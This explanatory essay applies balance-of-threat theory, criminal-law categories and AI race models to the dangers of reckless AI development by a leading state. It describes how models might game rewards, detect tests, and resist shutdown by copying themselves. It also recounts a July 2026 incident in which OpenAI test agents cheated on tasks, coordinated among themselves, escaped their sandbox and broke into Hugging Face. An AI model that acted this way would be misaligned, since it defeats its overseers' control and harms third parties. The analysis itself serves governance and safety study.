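# Reckless AI development by a leading state as a threat without hostile intent

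## Balance-of-threat theory and the leading AI states

Balance-of-threat theory is an explanation of why states form alliances. Stephen Walt, an American scholar of international relations, proposed it in a 1985 article and developed it in his book *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). Walt argues mainly that governments ally against whichever state looks most dangerous to them, which need not be the strongest. He had military cases in mind, above all the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a kind of danger that he did not design the theory to cover. American companies build the most capable AI systems, and a number of researchers think that a mistake with such systems could bring catastrophe on every country. That mistake could happen without anyone in Washington wishing another country ill.

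### Waltz on power

Walt was revising an older theory by Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who founded neorealism, also called structural realism. Waltz started from the fact that no government stands above states, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. With no higher authority to protect it, a state has to see to its own safety and cannot count on friendly states staying friendly.

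In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz argued that a state can have too much power as well as too little. A weak state may invite an attack that greater strength would have deterred, while a state that grows too strong may drive others to arm themselves and join forces against it. This reaction to excessive strength produces the balance of power. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz wrote that secondary states, when free to choose, "flock to the weaker side" because it is the stronger side that threatens them. The coalition they join must, however, be strong enough to deter an attack.

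This argument does not depend on the strong state's intentions. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz applied it to the United States, which then had no rival, and held that unbalanced power is a potential danger to others "whoever wields it". Waltz granted that the Americans meant well but expected them to keep frightening people anyway. Earlier bids for dominance, from Charles V and Louis XIV to Napoleon and Hitler, had all met resistance. The theory's weakness, as Waltz admitted, is that it does not predict when others will restore the balance, which makes its forecast hard to prove wrong.

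### Balancing and its alternatives

William Wohlforth, in the collection *America Unrivaled* (2002), gives the usual division of balancing into two kinds. In internal balancing, a great power increases its own military strength. In external balancing, it combines its capabilities with those of other states in an alliance. Britain's rearmament against Germany in the 1930s was internal balancing, but it came late. As one reason for the delay, Waltz recalls Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin saying that a call for rearmament in 1935 would have lost his party the next election. The alliance that France and Russia made against Germany in the 1890s was external balancing. Germany's leaders had believed such an alliance impossible, and Walt thinks their own conduct helped bring it about.

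Soft balancing is a milder response, in which a government hinders a powerful state through diplomacy, international institutions or economic measures without forming a military alliance against it. Russia in the 1990s was too weak to endanger the United States, but its leaders resented the decision to expand NATO eastward. They gave Washington little help in its confrontations with Iraq and Serbia, and Walt, in another chapter of *America Unrivaled*, argues that this made both harder to manage. Soft balancing appeals to weaker countries because it carries less risk of losing American protection or provoking American anger. A *Washington Monthly* review of a later book by Walt mentions it as one of many options, from outright opposition to accommodation, open to countries that cannot match American arms.

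Bandwagoning means aligning with the threatening or stronger state instead of against it. Europe in 1811, which Wohlforth describes, is a good example. Five coalitions against Napoleon had failed, and the small countries of the continent had little choice but to go along with France. Russia had a choice and collaborated with France against Britain, the only power still actively fighting, but Napoleon invaded Russia the following year.

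That sequel illustrates why Walt expects bandwagoning to be the less common choice. A government that joins a threatening state has to trust in that state's continued goodwill, and intentions change. Weak states bandwagon more often than strong ones because they can do little to affect the outcome and want to end up on the winning side. Randall Schweller, another realist, disputes that fear is the main motive. His *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) argues that states also side with a rising power to share in its gains rather than to appease it, which makes bandwagoning look less desperate.

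Walt adds that most governments facing a dangerous state would rather leave other states to counter it, a strategy scholars call buck-passing. A great power turns to balancing when it has no one to pass the buck to.

### Walt's four factors

Walt's objection to Waltz's balance-of-power theory rests largely on figures in the notes to *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (1988). In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 percent of the world's industrial production, against 19.2 percent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. After Russia left the war and the United States entered it, the side fighting Germany had 51.7 percent. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. Many governments therefore joined the stronger side, contrary to the idea that states simply align against it. Walt's explanation is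 that these governments all knew Germany's conduct had made it more dangerous than its stronger opponents.

The Cold War fits Waltz's version even less well. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 percent of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5 percent. The Americans also had far superior naval and air power and a clear lead in deliverable atomic weapons. Yet Japan and the major powers of Western Europe sided with the Americans. By the late 1980s the American alliance's economic output was more than three times that of the Soviet alliance. If governments balanced against power alone, such a large imbalance should not have lasted.

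Walt kept the idea of balancing but argued that governments balance against threats, and that the size of a threat depends on four factors. The first is aggregate power, the total of a state's population, wealth, natural resources and armed forces. The second is geographic proximity. The ability to project power declines with distance, so a neighbour is more worrying than an equally strong state across an ocean. The third is offensive power, the specific ability to attack or destabilise others, which includes mobile, long-range forces and an ideology that might spread and bring down governments. The fourth is how aggressive other governments perceive a state's intentions to be. Walt reasoned that a known aggressor is hard to appease, so its potential victims have no choice except to form a coalition strong enough to stop it.

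Each factor raises the threat when the others stay the same. If two states are equally powerful, the one that seems more aggressive is more likely to drive others to ally against it.

To test the theory, Walt examined the alliance policies of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. The Iranian crisis of 1946 is one example. Soviet troops had stayed in northern Iran after the Second World War, and the Iranian prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, at first tried conciliation, even bringing three members of the communist Tudeh party into the cabinet. In October the Shah had them removed and again asked the Americans for support. Until then, American officials had promised very little and had advised Iran to look to the United Nations for its security. They announced a modest sale of military equipment only afterwards. Iran's leaders could easily have justified siding with their stronger neighbour, but they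 resisted it. The case is less clear because the American ambassador privately encouraged them, and some historians think his encouragement was decisive.

Walt concedes that nobody has found a valid way to combine the theory's four factors, and that each is hard to measure by itself. Before the Second World War, the countries of Central and Eastern Europe did little to balance against Nazi Germany because they were also afraid of the Soviet Union and of one another. That explanation is plausible, but without a rule for combining the factors, the theory leaves a lot of room for judgement after the fact. Up to a point, a state's greater power makes others more likely to balance against it, but beyond that point they may decide that resistance is futile and stop trying.

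### Why the strongest state had few enemies

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States was stronger relative to other states than any state had been for centuries. Waltz's theory implied that other states would form a coalition against it, but none formed. Wohlforth notes that most major powers cut their defence spending instead.

Walt's explanation goes through the four factors. The enormous power of the United States alone gave other states some reason to worry. But two oceans separate it from the other major powers, which are close together and tend to fear each other more. One European diplomat remarked that Europeans could accept American leadership "but not one of our own". American offensive power was a real concern, and Walt expected China and Russia to object to American missile defence, which could weaken their nuclear deterrents. He judged American intentions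 favourably. He found the United States self-righteous and occasionally "trigger-happy", but saw no major power that feared conquest by it. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had been a great land power on the edge of both Europe and Asia, with forces suited to attack and leaders whom others believed to be aggressive.

Other scholars explain the lack of balancing against the United States differently. Wohlforth thinks the country was too far ahead for balancing to be worthwhile, and that geography made a counter-coalition even harder to assemble. John Ikenberry credits the institutions that tie the United States to its allies and a political system open enough for foreign governments to watch and lobby it. Walt accepts part of each explanation. His working paper *Keeping the World "Off-Balance"* (2000), an early version of the chapter, also drew on the theory of collective goods, arguing that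 any country restraining the United States would bear the burden while all the others shared the benefit. Waltz could always reply that a balance would form eventually.

These accounts are hard to separate on the evidence of a single decade, because little balancing should have occurred under any of them. They differ on what would change the situation. For Wohlforth, it is mainly a narrowing of the American lead. For Walt, the United States could also provoke a coalition against itself through its behavior, and it could lose the benign reading of its intentions, which dates from around 2002.

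### The American lead in AI

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available AI models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also put the United States and China at the forefront, though they doubt that China's government is trying to beat the Americans to the most advanced systems. Even a lead of some months could matter a lot if AI systems take over the research that produces their successors, so that each generation speeds up the next. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this feedback may already be visible.

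Companies do most AI development, with very little done by ministries. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, but the frontier models of 2026 are still commercial products. A "leading state" in AI therefore means the state whose companies or agencies build the most capable systems. Its government influences development mainly through the rules it sets or declines to set, and through decisions such as whether to let American firms sell advanced chips to China.

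The AI systems that worry people most do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence would match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would be far better than humans at nearly all of them. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate was a 50 percent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and expectations have since moved considerably earlier.

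Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. Rendall and colleagues explain how it might happen. Developers train a system by rewarding certain behaviour, but the reward only approximates what they want, so a capable system may find unintended ways to earn it. Good behaviour in training does not guarantee that the system has the intended goal, because many different goals could produce the same behaviour, and the differences may show only after the system is deployed. Current systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A superintelligent system with the wrong goal would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not pursue the goal afterwards. It might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running.

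A superintelligence that escaped its makers in California would soon become a problem for other countries, even if it were not conscious and did not hate anyone. Such an escape is not certain, and Rendall and colleagues do not claim that it is.

They expect that catastrophe could follow if one actor pursued superintelligence with malevolent intent and gained a decisive advantage over everyone else. They expect the same could happen if an actor failed to give its superintelligence safe goals, perhaps for lack of caution. Walt's theory accounts for the malevolent actor, whose intentions would alarm other governments much as Germany's once did. But a leading state that wishes nobody harm scores low on aggressive intentions, the theory's fourth factor, even though the risks its companies take could endanger every country, including its allies and itself.

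## Hostility, recklessness, negligence and accident in the conduct of states

Aggressive intentions, the fourth factor in Walt's theory, explain only one of the ways a government can endanger other countries. Criminal lawyers have more precise terms for the others, because courts regularly have to decide how much blame people deserve for harm they did not want. Applied to states, the categories of criminal law give four kinds of dangerous conduct: hostile, reckless, negligent, and accidental without fault.

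### Four kinds of dangerous conduct

Conduct is hostile when a government aims to harm, coerce or conquer another state. The nearest legal equivalent is purpose. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, a person acts purposely when causing the harm is their "conscious object".

Section 2.02 of the code also distinguishes recklessness from negligence. A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", while a negligent person is unaware of such a risk but "should be aware" of it. A driver who sees the brake warning light and sets off anyway is reckless, while one who has skipped every service for years and does not know the brakes are worn is negligent, though the danger may be the same. In both cases, the conduct must fall far short of how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.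 If the brakes fail the day after a competent mechanic passed them, the crash is an accident without fault.

Whether a risk is reckless depends largely on whether it is justifiable. Surgeons take substantial risks with patients' lives without being reckless, because the patients stand to benefit and have consented. Americans who want to move fast on AI argue that China may get there first if the United States slows down. President Trump's version, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This justification is much weaker for Indonesians or Brazilians, who would share the danger but not the victory and have not been asked for their consent. States have no jury to decide whether a risk was justified, as there would be in a criminal trial, so governments may disagree about whether it was reckless.

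Knowledge is also spread unevenly within a government, and an engineer in a technical agency may know of a danger that the president has never heard of. It makes more sense to judge a state by what the people with the power to stop the activity knew, and whether they had a reliable way to receive warnings. If a state counted as aware of whatever any of its employees knew, nearly every disaster would look reckless, since investigators can usually find somebody who wrote a memo warning of the danger. If only the leader's knowledge counted, governments would benefit from keeping their leaders uninformed. Where warnings existed but never reached anyone with the power to stop the activity, the government was negligent, even if each official did a reasonable job. Leaders who suspect the truth and avoid hearing it are more culpable. Under the code, a person who is aware of a high probability that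 something is so counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it is not so.

A foreign government judging how cautious the United States is about AI also has to consider that the next election could change American policy. President Biden issued an order in 2023 on standards for AI development, and the Trump administration revoked it (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

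### The sincere optimist

A government that has looked at the evidence and honestly thinks the risk is small is a fifth case, which does not fit neatly under any of these headings. It is not reckless in the code's sense, because it does not believe there is a substantial risk to disregard. Under section 2.04, a mistake of fact is a defence when it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. An honest mistake can rule out recklessness, but it must also be reasonable to rule out negligence. The code defines a reasonable belief as one that the person is "not reckless or negligent in holding".

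The question is then how the government formed its beliefs, rather than what they were. A government has a good defence if it consulted researchers who disagreed with it and paid for tests that could have proved it wrong, but not if it listened only to companies with money at stake.

The inquiry is difficult with AI because experts disagree widely. In a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Druzin and colleagues accept, however, that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it highly probable. An official who wants to believe the risk is small can find reputable scientists who agree.

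A government that puts the chance of worldwide catastrophe at one in a hundred and takes no precautions is reckless, however sincere it is. The risk is small but still substantial, since hardly anyone would board an airliner with a one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing. Optimism is a defence only if the government thinks the chance is negligible and has good grounds for thinking so.

### A state's duty to its neighbours

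The classic ruling on cross-border harm concerned a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and timber in Washington State in the 1920s and 1930s. Nobody accused Canada of intending the harm. A tribunal that the two governments set up ruled in 1938 and 1941 that Canada owed compensation and had to ensure that the smelter stopped causing damage.

The Corfu Channel case came closer to an accusation of hostility. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, and the International Court of Justice did not decide the point. In 1949 the court found that Albania must have known about the minefield and had failed to warn shipping. It had no direct proof of this knowledge, but inferred it from Albania's close watch on the channel and what lookouts on the coast could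 see. The court held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, describes the standard in such cases as due diligence, the care "expected of a good Government". A state that takes this care has met its obligation even if harm follows. States have disputed how much care is enough since at least 1872, when arbitrators in Geneva considered whether Britain had done enough to stop a private shipyard from building the *Alabama*, a warship the Confederacy used to raid American merchant ships. Britain argued that a government owed only the care it ordinarily took in domestic affairs. The arbitrators leaned towards a stricter American definition, and criticised the British for overlooking a neutral's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. On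 that reasoning, a modern government could not excuse itself by arguing that its laws gave it no power over AI companies.

The Commission's 2001 articles on preventing harm across borders are the fullest statement of the duty. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to other countries, or at least to minimise the risk. The articles apply to lawful activities and cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of lesser harm, so an AI project would not be exempt merely because catastrophe was unlikely. The Commission judged risk by what a properly informed observer would have recognised, even if the people in charge underestimated it or were unaware of it. Sincere optimism is therefore not an excuse in itself, but a state is not at fault if no informed observer could have seen the danger.

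The required care rises with the danger, and the Commission expected more of rich countries with developed institutions. Governments must keep up with new science and look for hazardous activities they have not yet recognised. They must also require prior authorisation for such activities, assess the possible harm abroad before granting it, and notify the countries at risk. In an emergency they must warn those countries without delay. The countries at risk have a say in how the state manages the danger, but no veto. However, a government may withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, an exception that would matter a great deal for AI.

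It is uncertain whether the articles would cover AI. They apply only to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences", a phrase the Commission used to exclude the effects of monetary and social policy. Chemical pollution of a river qualifies, but data theft probably does not. A power grid failure caused by an escaped AI system is a harder case, because the damage would be physical but, unlike damage from explosives, would not result from the physical properties of the thing that caused it.

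The articles are also not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly took note of them. The United Nations' official index page, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, lists no treaty based on them. The underlying duty not to damage other states' environment is better established, since the International Court of Justice confirmed in 1996 that it is part of international law.

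Druzin and colleagues start instead from the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious and irreversible harm, and combine it with the right to life in human rights law. They conclude that states are already obliged to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. This argument avoids the problem of physical consequences, but they concede that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope, which leaves a reluctant government plenty of room to disagree.

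### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

Like the Trail smelter, the leading AI laboratories belong to companies. A state can be responsible for harm a company does if the state failed in its own duty to regulate, or if the law treats the company's conduct as an act of the state. Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed in its duty to regulate after the chemical firm Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986. For private businesses, the Commission limited this duty to setting up an adequate regulatory framework and applying it.

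The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, reprinted in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission* (2006), set out when a company's conduct counts as the state's. It counts if the company is using governmental powers given to it by law, as a private prison operator might, or if it acts on the government's instructions or under its direction or control. A government may also adopt the conduct afterwards, as Iran did in 1979 when Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the students who had seized the American embassy.

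Control is a demanding test. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that it would have been answerable for their abuses only if it had effective control of the particular operations. By analogy, a defence contract with an AI company would not turn all of the company's research into government conduct, but a national programme like the Manhattan Project, with officials running the laboratories, would do so.

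Under these rules, a government that keeps its distance from AI companies is less likely to have to answer for their mistakes as its own, although it probably also knows less about what they are doing. It still has a duty to regulate them, and the more dangerous their work becomes, the harder it is to defend that distance as due diligence.

### One unsafe system under three governments

Suppose that a company's AI system escapes during testing and shuts down hospital computers in several neighbouring countries. The same incident could happen under three governments that differ only in what they knew. The first had read a test report showing that the system could get round its restrictions, and let the company continue because a rival country was close behind. The second had never asked the company for the report. The third had insisted on every known test, and none of them could have revealed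 the flaw.

The government that read the report and went ahead was reckless. The one that never asked was negligent, if a careful government would have asked. The one that insisted on every test had an accident without fault. If the 2001 articles covered the case, a lawyer applying them would make little distinction between the first two governments, because both failed in due diligence. Only the third would have met its obligation.

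The hospitals' patients are equally badly off in all three versions, but their governments can expect different responses afterwards. The careful government will stop once it learns of the flaw. The negligent one may need only to be given the warning, or to be embarrassed into passing a reporting law. The reckless government already knew about the risk, so its neighbours would have to change what it stands to gain or lose by going ahead. If a government had read the same report and sincerely thought the fears exaggerated, repeating the report would not change its mind, though better evidence might.

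### The Hugging Face intrusion

Real cases are harder to classify. In July 2026 AI agents, copies of a model that carry out computer tasks on their own, escaped an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, published its own *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Both companies are American, so the case did not set one state against another, but it left an unusually full record of who knew what.

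OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks to find out how capable its models were and what safeguards they would need. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and the test's designers suspected that some of these were impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered that they could leave one another messages, and began working together. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and about 700 in the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack anything outside the test, and their instructions restricted them to one intended route for each task. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. They nevertheless ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

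OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. The leaders handling that response had not grasped the significance of agents communicating with one another. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

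For these tests, OpenAI deliberately disabled the filters that its products use to block dangerous hacking activity, because they would have prevented it from measuring the models' full ability. That choice was defensible if the test environment was secure. The absence of automated monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour is harder to defend, since OpenAI already used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

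The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Suspicious activity inside OpenAI's systems set off the company's own alarm on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began. The next day, OpenAI staff connected that activity to the intrusion and informed Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, nearly eight weeks after the first signs in May.

Hostility is an implausible explanation, since OpenAI did not want the break-in and gained nothing from it. An accident without fault is hardly more plausible. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a summary released the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have", which is close to an admission of negligence.

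Negligence seems the best description of the company as a whole. People saw warnings, but nobody presented them together to someone with the authority to stop the tests and the understanding to see why that was necessary. The decisions to let the test run on in June and to resume in July were arguably reckless, because staff already knew that agents had gone beyond what anyone had authorised. But staff appear to have treated this as only a software security problem, when it was also evidence of what the agents would try next. If so, they overlooked the risk rather than consciously accepting it.

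That judgement relies heavily on OpenAI's account. METR's inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI set, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR says it noted any redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The May warnings, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's response were outside METR's remit. Its investigators had more material than they could read in six days on site, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

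### What outsiders can observe

For several days, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model powered it. A foreign defence ministry in the same position would have had to guess whether the attack came from a spy agency or a failed experiment.

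Published safety frameworks, in which companies set out the dangers they test for and the safeguards they promise, are the easiest evidence for outsiders to get. OpenAI had a framework, an internal advisory group and a board committee to oversee its safety work, and the intrusion happened anyway. A framework is useful mainly as a standard for judging later conduct. Outsiders cannot tell from it which monitors are running on a given test.

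Outside testing is better evidence, but testers often see only products that are on sale or about to be. Most of the damage in July was done by an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's customers had protections that were missing from the internal tests, so anyone judging the company by its products would have thought it more careful than it was.

Incident reports can mislead in the other direction, because a company that investigates itself and publishes the results looks worse than one that keeps quiet. Ranking companies by how many incidents they admit to would therefore be a mistake. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins in the following weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledged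 that this had affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. METR now wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the worst investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Voluntary disclosure has limits. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still left some things undisclosed. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and other state attorneys general have asked it to preserve documents. Foreign governments usually have no such power over an American company. The Commission's 2001 commentary offers a partial remedy by placing a heavier burden of proof on the state where the hazard originates than on the states complaining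 about it. A government that wants others to believe it has been diligent would then have to provide evidence.

Observers can also learn from delays if they distinguish two kinds. A long gap between an event and its discovery suggests poor monitoring, while a long gap between discovery and notification suggests concealment, or at least that the company put its reputation ahead of other people's safety. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took a long time to discover its role but disclosed it soon afterwards. Observers could work that out only after OpenAI had published its timeline, and most foreign governments would want to check such a timeline before relying on it.

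### Carelessness, a bid for dominance, or both

In the July test, OpenAI, an American company, measured how well an unreleased model could hack with its safety filters switched off. OpenAI says it needed to know the model's abilities to design safeguards, and the published record supports this. But a government preparing a cyberweapon would want the same measurement, so the test might look like work on a weapon to an analyst in Beijing.

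Political evidence is just as ambiguous. Rendall and colleagues describe the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race. Officials would remove regulations if they thought the dangers were exaggerated, but also if they expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the others and were willing to gamble on being first. Some American writers have argued that superintelligence could bring such dominance, so foreign suspicion has some basis. That suspicion can also contribute to a security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response.

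Some evidence would help separate the two explanations. A government that seeks dominance has strong reasons to hide its progress and refuse inspectors. A merely careless one might also refuse them because of the cost or embarrassment, but it has less to lose by admitting them. Slowing down at real expense is evidence against both explanations. After the intrusion, OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold, but foreigners can infer little about Washington from a company's decision.

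A leading state can also be both hostile and reckless. Under the Model Penal Code, courts consider a person's state of mind separately for each element of an offence, so someone may intend one result and be reckless about another. An arsonist who burns down a warehouse to ruin a competitor may disregard the risk to a watchman asleep inside. Similarly, a government might build superintelligence to coerce its main rival and, in its hurry, disregard the danger of losing control. It would then be hostile towards the rival and reckless towards everyone else, including its allies and its own citizens.

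Hostile aims also tend to make carelessness worse. A government that regards its AI programme as a weapon will want to keep it secret, which excludes people who might catch a mistake. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The laboratory was part of a secret biological weapons programme, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

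## Why a leader that means no harm may still endanger others

The Soviet officials responsible for the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak were making weapons, but a government with no hostile aims can also have reasons to risk other people's lives. Most of the possible losses may fall on foreigners, a rival may be taking similar risks, or the government may sincerely underestimate the danger.

### Who wins the prize and who pays for the catastrophe

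Suppose that a leading state can develop superintelligence slowly or quickly, and that getting there first is worth 100 to it. If it goes slowly, it has a 50 percent chance of being first, and the chance of a worldwide catastrophe is 1 percent. If it hurries, these chances rise to 95 percent and 5 percent. A catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000 for the leader and 10,000 for the rest of the world.

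Hurrying raises the leader's chance of winning the prize by 45 percentage points, an expected gain of 45. It also raises the chance of catastrophe by four points, an expected loss of 40 for the leader. The leader comes out 5 ahead, so it hurries. The rest of the world has no share in the prize and an expected loss of 400. A government that hurried on the basis of this calculation would be reckless but not hostile, since it would gain nothing from a catastrophe and would much rather avoid one.

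Economists call a cost that falls on people who took no part in the decision an externality. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) see this pattern in competition over dangerous technology, where the benefits are often private and the risks widely spread. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) give a Cold War example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without waiting for his order, though he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a nuclear war. The benefit went to the United States and its allies, but neutral countries would have shared the fallout.

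In the example, if a catastrophe would also destroy the prize, the leader gains 40.75 from hurrying and loses 40, so it comes out only slightly ahead. It would slow down for its own sake if hurrying added more than 4.5 points to the risk. If it counted everybody's losses as its own, it would slow down at about 0.4 points. When the added risk is between those two figures, hurrying serves the leader's interest but not the world's.

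The leading state would also slow down if it expected to pay for a little over 1 percent of the damage abroad. Compensation worked in the Trail smelter case, in which Canada paid the United States for damage from a Canadian smelter's fumes, but a government that had just caused a worldwide catastrophe might no longer exist to pay.

### Racing to the precipice

The leader loses so much by slowing down in this example because somebody else might win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competitors can push one another into danger. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability is random, between zero and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

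The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. A winner with safety of 0.7 therefore has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, which is as bad for the losers as for the winner. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward other teams. A team with enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

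Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose that all the teams have chosen safety *s*, and one of them considers shaving off a sliver, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, because it replaces a rival's success with its own. However, the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The two effects cancel when

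*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or, if that comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With two teams, enmity of 1 and μ of 1, safety is 0.5 and disaster is as likely as not. With five teams it is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

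| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams makes every case safer. A higher μ does too, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

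The surprising result is that teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team has a reason to gamble if it knows it is weak, and to cut corners if it knows its rival is close behind.

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once, so their result does not mean that secrecy is good for safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances steadily. The danger grows as the leading firm's technology gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, the leading firm races only to a certain distance beyond the safety threshold and then pauses. In between, either outcome can sustain itself. Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm that can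 hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

Both results make sense, because knowing that a rival is close encourages corner-cutting, while being able to see that a rival has slowed down makes it less dangerous to slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

### When a longer lead makes the leader safer

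Armstrong and colleagues found that when every team knows every other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.2, and it would prefer a roughly one-in-five chance of success to a hated rival's victory. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.3 so that the runner-up could not win even with no precautions. A lead of 0.6 would let the leader keep safety at 0.6. On this reasoning, a country that wants to be careful should get well ahead first.

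Stafford and colleagues found that a longer lead sometimes has the opposite effect. In their model, two states are learning to use a risky military technology, and each has a chance of moving up a level of knowledge in every period. Either can deploy at any time, choosing between the most powerful version it can build and a weaker one it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that reaches the top level can deploy without risk, so states have a reason to wait. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1.

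If the two states are level and both wait, each has an even chance of losing, which is an expected loss of *e*/2. A state that deploys the weaker version now may settle the contest and avoid that loss, but it may also cause a disaster. Suppose enmity, *e*, is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 1 percent. If a state's technology has a 3 percent chance of settling the contest, the state expects to gain 0.0075 and lose 0.01 by deploying, so it waits. If the chance is 10 percent, it expects to gain 0.025, so it deploys.

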